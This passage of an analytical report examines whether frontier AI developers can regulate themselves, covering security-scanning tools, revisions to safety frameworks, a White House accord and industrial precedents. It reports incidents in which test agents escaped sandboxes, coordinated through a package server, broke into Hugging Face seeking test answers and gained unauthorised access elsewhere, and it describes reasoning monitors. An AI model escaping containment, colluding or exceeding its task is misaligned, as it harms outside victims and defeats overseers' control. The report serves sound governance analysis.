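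Maintainers can reach quite different conclusions. In November Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, published his assessment of 34 reports from Anthropic. He had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, about three quarters of those he had decided on, and confirmed six as low severity. He had nine still to assess. These results don't refute the 94.2% figure, because they cover one project and VulnCheck links the reports to Anthropic's newer scanning service, which leaves much of the checking to maintainers. But they show that maintainers can infer little from that figure about an unreviewed report, and nearly two thirds of the reports Anthropic has sent had no outside review.

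Claude and maintainers also disagree about severity. Garrity found that, among findings both had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers classed only 51.3% that way. With so many findings in the top categories, Claude's ratings would give maintainers little help in deciding which reports to read first.

OpenAI's published figures are harder to interpret. It reported that false positives from Codex Security had fallen by more than 50% during testing, but gave no starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 80% to 35% or from 10% to 4%. OpenAI also argued that the tool produces little noise, citing critical issues found in under 0.1% of code changes. That figure shows that the tool seldom raises a critical alarm, but it doesn't show how many of those alarms were correct.

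The opposite error, missing a real flaw, is even harder to measure. OpenAI's tool found 92% of the flaws in a set of test repositories, but those flaws had already been discovered or planted. Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in ordinary software, so a clean scan might mean that the code is sound or that it has flaws of a kind the tool doesn't recognise.

VulnCheck also questions whether the flaws matter. It credits 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used. But a successful programme would also leave few flaws for attackers to use, since it aims to repair them first. An expert would have to examine the flaws individually to tell harmless ones from those repaired in time.

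### Who gets the stronger model

A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so both Anthropic and OpenAI limit access to their strongest security models. In its May update, Anthropic argued that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. The UK AI Security Institute had found that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. Schneier, however, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, keeping it from the public gives defenders less of a head start than Anthropic suggests. The institute's result doesn't settle this, because the institute tested whether models could carry out attacks with many steps, which is a different skill from finding flaws.

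Anthropic has since widened access in stages. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with the company's partners, the security industry and the US government. In August, Anthropic began letting business customers scan their code with the successor model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions, so they can't ask it to write an attack.

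This is a sensible way to lower the risk, but it doesn't remove the risk entirely. A list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to an attacker. Anthropic says the service is for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a repository, and Anthropic does not explain in the announcement how it checks ownership.

These restrictions are also good for business. Customers need an Enterprise plan to run a Mythos 5 scan and pay for it at the usual rates, and security companies that want the model in their products must get access from Anthropic. OpenAI similarly limits its more capable and permissive tools to "verified defenders" (OpenAI's *Daybreak*). In July it published the code for Codex Security's command-line program but kept the scanner restricted. *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (Constantin, 2026) described this as part of a "land grab" for the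 market. The companies' charitable offers, Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security and OpenAI's $1 billion programme for defenders, mostly provide use of their own models, which costs them less than cash would and may bring in customers.

Restricted release also gives a private company a say in who is protected first. Anthropic has said it will expand Glasswing with "US and allied governments" and give priority to critical infrastructure. An electricity company in a country outside that group may run much of the same open-source software but has to wait for maintainers to publish fixes. Some of the first partners have other dealings with Anthropic. Google, for example, supplies it with computing power and competes with it in AI. Still, billions of people use Google's software, so a selection based only on security would probably have included the company.

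Outsiders therefore can't tell from a decision to admit Google whether Anthropic made it for security, for profit or as a favour to a supplier. They could learn more from the refusals. If Anthropic had turned away a hospital network with strong security while admitting a large customer with weaker controls, that would suggest a commercial motive. It would also help to know whether access widened once competitors released equally capable models, because the security case for holding back would then be weaker. In its August announcement, Anthropic mentions "strict security control requirements" for the organisations it admits, but doesn't list them or say whom it has refused.

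## Self-regulation: what developers promise and how the promises have held

Anthropic wrote the conditions for access to its strongest security model, and it decides which organisations meet them. Developers also set the conditions for more consequential decisions, such as whether to train a more dangerous model and when to release it, and judge for themselves whether those conditions are met.

### What counts as self-regulation

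Self-regulation can be the work of one company or of a whole industry, as long as no outsider writes, applies or enforces the rules.

Internal quality control is narrower than self-regulation. A company that tests its filter before each release is checking a product against its own specification. Even a company that cared nothing for the public would have reason to do this, because faulty products drive customers away. Self-regulation includes rules that the company would profit from breaking, such as a promise to hold back a finished model that customers are waiting for.

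An industry code is a set of rules that competitors agree on, usually run by an association. A code can protect a careful company from losing business to a careless one if both follow it. But the members pay for the association, so it has a reason not to punish or expel them.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation" in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A company writes rules to suit its own operations, and a public agency approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff do most of the checking, but they must tell the agency if managers overrule them. The rules come from people who know the business, but breaking an approved rule is illegal, so the company cannot quietly drop one that becomes inconvenient. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that the agency would have many more sets of rules to review, and that compliance staff who depend on the company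 for their jobs may never be fully independent.

Frontier developers mostly write and enforce their own rules without such an agency, although California, New York and the European Union have started to require them to publish safety frameworks (Anthropic, 2026).

### What developers have put in place

Safety frameworks began as if-then rules that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

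Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. For such models, Anthropic promises to maintain access controls, protection against model theft, and filters at least as strong as its first Constitutional Classifiers.

Under the policy, Anthropic's experts draft a risk report on its models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the report is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only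 if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the same risk anyway.

OpenAI has a similar hierarchy. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a group of safety staff makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

Developers have also made joint pledges to the White House, in 2023 and again in 2026. The table compares these with Anthropic's own rules.

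| Instrument | Who wrote it | Who can change it | Who learns of a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework | Anthropic | Its board, after consulting the trust | Designated executives, then the board; the public if Anthropic chooses | Whatever correction Anthropic decides on |
| Anthropic's release decisions | Anthropic | Its board, by changing the framework | The board and the trust, which receive the decisions | The same |
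| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Its board, by changing the framework | At least 200 staff, who see the full text | Criticism from staff, and from outside reviewers in some cases |
| 2023 White House commitments | The White House and the companies | The same parties | Nobody had the job of checking | No set penalty |
| 2026 White House Accord | The White House and six companies | The same parties | A committee of each company's own board | No set penalty |

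Anthropic's own staff are probably the strongest check in the table. They can report a suspected breach anonymously, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public. Unlike an outsider, an engineer who has read the full risk report can recognise a misleading public version. But in July 2026 Anthropic reduced the number of people who get the full report, which it had promised to all staff with ordinary security clearance and now promises to at least 200. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

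Anthropic also plans to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good. An outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether the model has reached that level. The trust can request a review in other cases.

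### How the 2023 pledges scored

In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. More companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public record against the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scores, all at least 60%, went to the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

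Companies that signed the same document thus differed widely in their publicly visible behavior. The scores depend on what companies publish, so OpenAI's 83% doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises. A company that tests thoroughly but publishes little would score badly, while one with a good publications team might score better than its conduct deserves. The study found that, two years on, it was still highly uncertain what companies had done to meet the commitments, and attributed this to vague wording and the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the companies or informing the public.

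The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has a panel of experts grade companies on a wider range of practices. In its December 2025 index, none of the eight companies received an overall grade above C+, and none received more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that outperforms people. The institute's views influence what it chooses to grade, but even a sympathetic reader would have trouble finding a complete plan of that kind in these companies' publications.

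A promise is easier to judge when it includes a number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team responsible had never received close to that amount. OpenAI did not publish how it divided its computing power, so the public learned of the shortfall only through insiders.

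### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic's framework has the best-documented history, because the company has published all nine versions and lists the changes in each. Anthropic has kept several of its promises at some expense. In May 2025 it put its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards into effect for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, and it says the framework led it to develop better filters. In February 2026 it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. By April it had met two of the goals in its new safety roadmap.

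Anthropic has also changed requirements after missing them. On its page of policy updates, it listed four shortfalls from the first year. It had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it had replaced a test that the policy specified without updating the policy. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and the tests in one field had not been designed to leave the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and a three-day delay would worry few people. It then extended the deadline to six months and removed the fixed safety margin, which it said the science could not yet support. Both changes may have been sensible, but Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to make them, while a company that answers to a regulator would have needed permission.

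In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of people its security had to stop from stealing a model. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by one of the few employees capable of it. The argument is reasonable, but because of the timing, an outsider can't tell whether it prompted the change or whether Anthropic had found that it couldn't meet the old standard in time.

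The largest change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. It split the old requirements into measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other developers do and recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The rewrite changed what Anthropic would have to do about more dangerous models in the future. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance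 research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic gave several reasons for changing its policy. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, and slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results about models that were already out of date. It had hoped that such evidence would persuade governments to act, but the US government had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to achieve some of the security the old policy seemed to require at higher levels, citing a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

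Anthropic's main argument for easing its safety restrictions was that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

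Critics replied that Anthropic had known about competitors when it made the promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had spoken of revising the policy as they learned more, but never of following it only if others did the same. The commenter argued that Anthropic could have written such a condition into the policy if it had intended one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic had broken its promises. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside Anthropic, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake and did not work there when the company made them.

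Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would do little good. It also deserves some credit for announcing the change openly, when it could have kept the old wording and defined the higher levels so loosely that any model would pass. But people were relying on the promise to hold when keeping it would hurt Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew it before that situation arose, so nobody will find out whether the company would have paused.

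Later revisions went in both directions. In April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. In July Anthropic redefined automated AI research, the threshold that helps determine when outside review is compulsory. A model now crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. To meet the second condition, the pace must be about twice both what Anthropic would have expected without AI's help and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.

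Suppose, to use invented numbers, that models improved by 10 points a year in the best period before AI helped with research, and would now improve by only 4 without that help. If they actually improve by 10, AI has made progress two and a half times as fast, but they would cross the threshold only at 20. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not indicate. Someone worried about how much AI research people still control could reasonably set it lower. The choice of threshold had practical consequences, because Anthropic had written in February that crossing an earlier version of it was becoming hard to rule out.

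### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI had already made some of its requirements depend on competitors. Under its April 2025 framework, it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Its reasoning, which resembles Anthropic's, is that withholding a dangerous ability protects few people if that ability is already available elsewhere.

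In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, with good evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay if necessary to match them.

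In the situation between these two, several companies are close together and at least one is careless. This is roughly the danger Anthropic says it wants to prepare for, and the policy promises no delay in it. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but leaves that to its own judgement. It also decides which situation it is in, often with little information about what its rivals have built.

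Such clauses can also reinforce one another. If OpenAI relaxes a safeguard because a careless rival has released a dangerous model, Anthropic can point to two competitors with weaker safeguards when it argues that its own model adds little risk. Each step might be defensible, but the whole industry would still move closer to the standard of its least careful member. OpenAI's promise to stay above the rival's level slows this but doesn't stop it, because OpenAI could keep the promise by being only slightly better than a very careless rival. A common minimum that no company could lower would solve the problem, which is why Anthropic's policy says that the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers.

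### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which made the 2023 commitments, are not among them.

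The text, about a page long, says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. Internal controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that those controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

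Recent incidents prompted the mention of models breaking into systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to these failures. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI already had people doing something like the work of the accord's internal layers. Another internal team would not help much in such a case unless it could take its warnings to someone above the executives, so the board committee may be the most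 important of the four layers.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

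The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with the White House's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to convene its board committee. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist, the companies will write those standards themselves, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the agreement and asked who would audit the auditors. Her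 question is fair, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a stricter answer.

The government has meanwhile put some pressure on companies outside the accord. In October the task force told them to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) traced the order to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Reporting to the state would move towards enforced self-regulation if companies faced a known penalty for staying silent.

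Other parts of the government's approach are secret. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems. Until it is published, the public can't know what the companies have agreed to or whether they have done it.

### Chemical companies and nuclear operators

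Other dangerous industries have regulated themselves for long enough to produce results. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. Companies had to sign up to the programme to remain members, but in the early years they reported on their own progress and no outsider had to verify their reports.

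Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared the toxic emissions that each American plant had to report to the government with the level expected for its size and type of production. Between 1987 and 1996, members improved more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse pollution were also more likely to join. The association had not expelled any member for breaking the code, and King and Lenox concluded that a code without explicit penalties attracts companies that want the reputation without the effort.

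The programme had some benefit. A later study by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that members' plants had fewer accidents than similar plants owned by non-members. One plausible explanation is that companies have more reason to prevent accidents than to cut routine emissions, because an explosion destroys their own equipment and makes the news, while most of the harm from emissions falls on other people. If that is right, self-regulation works best where breaking the rule would hurt the company anyway. In the 2000s the association began to require outside certification of members' management systems.

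American nuclear operators had more success. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other operators, regularly spend a week or two inspecting each plant. INPO grades the plant and presents the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, where the head of a badly run company has to face the others. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

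Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted INPO's criticism for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's leaders a damning assessment of its management, and senior executives soon left. INPO explained in detail what was wrong, but the company changed only after the regulator closed the plant.

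Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer in the decades after INPO's founding. The regulator also tightened its rules during those decades, so INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. Neither of them caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio before workers discovered in 2002 that it had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential because it expects operators to be more candid that way. The public therefore can't check INPO's grades, but a public regulator with its own inspectors watches the same plants.

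The nuclear operators faced expert inspectors with access to every plant, a financial penalty for poor grades and a regulator that could close a reactor. In its early years, Responsible Care had none of these to enforce its own codes. The accord gives frontier developers the beginnings of inspection, but no insurer or regulator has to act on what the auditors find.

Nuclear operators also had more reason to cooperate. Each knew that another accident like Three Mile Island, at any plant, could turn the public against all of them. AI developers share some of that risk, since a disaster at one company could bring strict laws for the rest. But when INPO began, most American electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an operator could lend its best engineers to inspect another's reactor without helping a competitor. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see the training methods that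 Anthropic removes from its public reports. A developer that holds back a model for three months may also lose customers to a rival, a risk that utilities didn't face when they shut a reactor for repairs.

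## Does good safety work show that a developer can regulate itself?

People who argue from good safety tools to self-regulation seldom spell out the steps, but the argument needs all of these:

1. The tool works.
2. It covers the places where the serious risk lies.
3. The company keeps it in place when that is costly.
4. Outsiders would learn if the company did not.
5. Therefore, outside rules would add little.

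Tests of a tool mainly provide evidence for or against the first premise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 95% sure a filter works and 70% sure of each of the next three premises. If the four premises are independent, the chance that all are true is about 33%. A perfect test result for the filter would raise that only to about 34%. But the premises may not be independent. A company that builds a good filter may also be more likely to use it widely and keep it switched on, and the strongest defense of the argument depends on that link.

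There is good evidence that the best tools work. Expert attackers now need far more time to beat the strongest filters, and software maintainers have fixed hundreds of flaws that AI tools found. Testers still get past the filters, but a filter can be worth using even if skilled attackers can beat it. The argument's other premises are harder to support.

### Does the tool cover the serious risks?

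Brundage and colleagues use "abstraction error" to mean treating a sound finding about one part of a system or company as if it settled the risk of the whole. They describe four forms of this error.

An assessor may look only at the most visible system. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Her more than two dozen sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. For example, an unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Staff at both companies were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, in which case tests on public products would miss even more of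 the risk.

A model can cause harm without anyone asking it to, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. A defender of the companies could argue that filters exist to stop strangers from getting help with weapons and that only employees use the internal models, but that argument addresses only misuse by customers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes in unusual detail an incident that illustrates the other three forms of abstraction error. OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. Many copies of the model, called agents, worked on separate tasks in sandboxes without internet access. They got out through a server that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test.

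Parts of a system that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. The sandboxes kept the agents apart and offline, and the package server had internet access only to download software. Each arrangement looked reasonable, but the agents could write files to the server, so they used it as a message board. They also found a flaw that let them send internet requests through it. Agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone then shared passwords and divided up the work. In one case, an agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Testing one agent in one sandbox would not have revealed any of this.

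Settings can also change after a test, or differ between the system tested and the one in use. For example, a launch-week test of Fable 5's biology filter no longer applies because Anthropic has since retrained the filter. Settings can have a very large effect. After the break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could make a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same kind of test. Someone who had examined only the ChatGPT set-up would have correctly found that it behaved well, but would not have learned how the model behaved in other set-ups.

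The fourth error is to assume that a company is secure because its product is well guarded. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its filter, however good the filter is. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a cluster of research computers, while the company's products kept running and customers' data was unaffected. The agents were looking for test answers, but a thief with the same access might have looked for weights.

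Developers can answer much of this criticism well. They deliberately turn down safeguards during such tests because they could not otherwise learn what a model can do. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) cites experts who blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. OpenAI also has a tool that monitors models' written reasoning. The company ran the current version on records of the incident and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model of similar ability with access to tools.

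This is evidence that the monitor works well. It also means that OpenAI had already invested heavily in such monitoring but had not turned it on for these tests. No test of the monitor could have revealed that, because the mistake was in deciding where to run it.

### Does the company keep it in place when that is costly?

Both companies have at times delayed training for safety reasons. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. In late August, its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. It also temporarily halted some training after its models broke into outside systems, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-written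 entry in a public incident log.

Anthropic lost military business when it refused to let the US military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves wide room for military use. Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will give up money for a principle, but a customer can often go to another company when one holds back.

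However, developers have also withdrawn promises, and the best-known example is Anthropic's commitment to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

No company can prove that it will always put safety first, so it would be unfair to demand that proof. Repeated sacrifices are about the best evidence available. But OpenAI's pause came after a break-in that had made the news, and within weeks 15 US states had told the company to preserve its documents. A company in that position has strong reasons to stop and fix things even if it cares only about its own survival. The harder case is a danger that only staff know about, when a rival is about to release a better model.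 Several employees of frontier developers told Mills they feared that executives would then choose profit. They may be wrong, but they are better placed to judge than the public is.

### Would outsiders learn if it did not?

Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

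Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs much earlier. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their sandbox. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised a second alert, and the staff on duty decided the test did not need to stop. Outsiders learned of both warnings only after the breach.

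Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that Anthropic found three break-ins by its models only when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic might not have reviewed those runs if Hugging Face had not been attacked.

The companies' supporters can point out that outsiders learned about these events in detail. OpenAI published a long technical report that includes embarrassing extracts from its agents' reasoning, and it let METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, investigate and publish their own account. Outside testers also found more cases themselves. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

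But the first report came from a victim that had its own security team and was free to talk. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, nobody outside would have had anything to report. Outsiders also couldn't have tested the research model that led the attack, because they had no access to it. The law may not require disclosure in such a case. The Next Web points out that European duties to report serious incidents begin when a company puts a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with this one.

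Voluntary disclosure also doesn't show outsiders how many incidents there were in total. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI told the public about six further cases on September 16. Ten days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) described a far larger number under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many may be trivial, and sorting them takes time, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI hid anything. But outsiders cannot tell whether the six were the worst, the easiest to explain or the first that staff had finished examining.

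This is the weakest premise, and it also weakens the previous one. If outsiders don't hear about it when a company drops a safeguard, then the costly decisions they do hear about are a sample biased in the company's favor.

Even if every premise were true of one developer, the conclusion would not follow, because its rivals might be careless. But the argument's failure does not justify any particular rule. A government can regulate badly, so each proposed rule needs its own evidence. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a security company executive, who complained that White House restrictions had made models harder to use for defence.

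### When safety work is a credible signal

The best argument for trusting developers is that their safety work is a sign of what they are like in general. A company that builds a good filter has spent money and engineers' time that it could have used more profitably, and it learns things that governments need to know. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* says there was a reasonable case for letting the companies lead, since they understood their systems best and ordinary regulation could not keep up. The July incident supports this. Only OpenAI had the model and the records, so no regulator could have discovered alone that different instructions and software make a model a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure. Rules written without such knowledge might require the wrong precautions.

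As evidence of competence, this is strong. A company cannot bluff its way through months of attacks by experts. Commitment is harder to infer, because a careless company may have reasons to build a good filter too. Economists treat a signal as credible when only the right kind of sender would find it worth sending. If B is what a company gains when people believe it is careful, the condition is:

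cost to a careful company < B < cost to a careless company

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reputation for care is worth $100 million and a good filter costs any company $40 million. Careful and careless companies will both build the filter, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Now suppose a company can instead let outside inspectors read its internal records and publish what they find, at a cost of $40 million in staff time. A careless company would refuse, because it would also expect to lose $200 million when the inspectors published. Accepting the inspectors would therefore be evidence that a company is careful.

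A safeguard that earns money is even weaker evidence, because a careless company would build it even without getting credit for it. Anthropic's stricter cybersecurity filter for Fable 5 helped bring the model back on the market, and code-security tools attract paying customers. The profit doesn't make these safeguards less useful to the public, but it makes them poor evidence of what a company would do if safety work lost it money.

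How much companies spend on safety matters for the same reason. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and suggested that investment in their jobs looked like "a rounding error" beside spending on more powerful systems. Headcount is a crude measure because it leaves out computing power and engineers in other teams who work on safety part of the time. But if the true share of spending is anywhere near that small, a careless company could afford to copy the effort.

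A company's statements to investors are revealing in another way, because it is asking them for money. Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned in its October 2026 filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic gave up little by including the warning. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, Anthropic expected shareholders to see that willingness as a drawback, and those shareholders now have a say in whether it lasts.

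### The charge of safetywashing

Critics sometimes call developers' safety work "safetywashing". They may mean either of two things by it, and the evidence for each is quite different.

In research, "safetywashing" refers to presenting a more capable model as a safer one. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how easily this could happen. They gave each of dozens of models a single capability score by combining its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then checked whether safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings matched exactly, zero would mean they were unrelated, and a negative figure would mean one tended to reverse the other.

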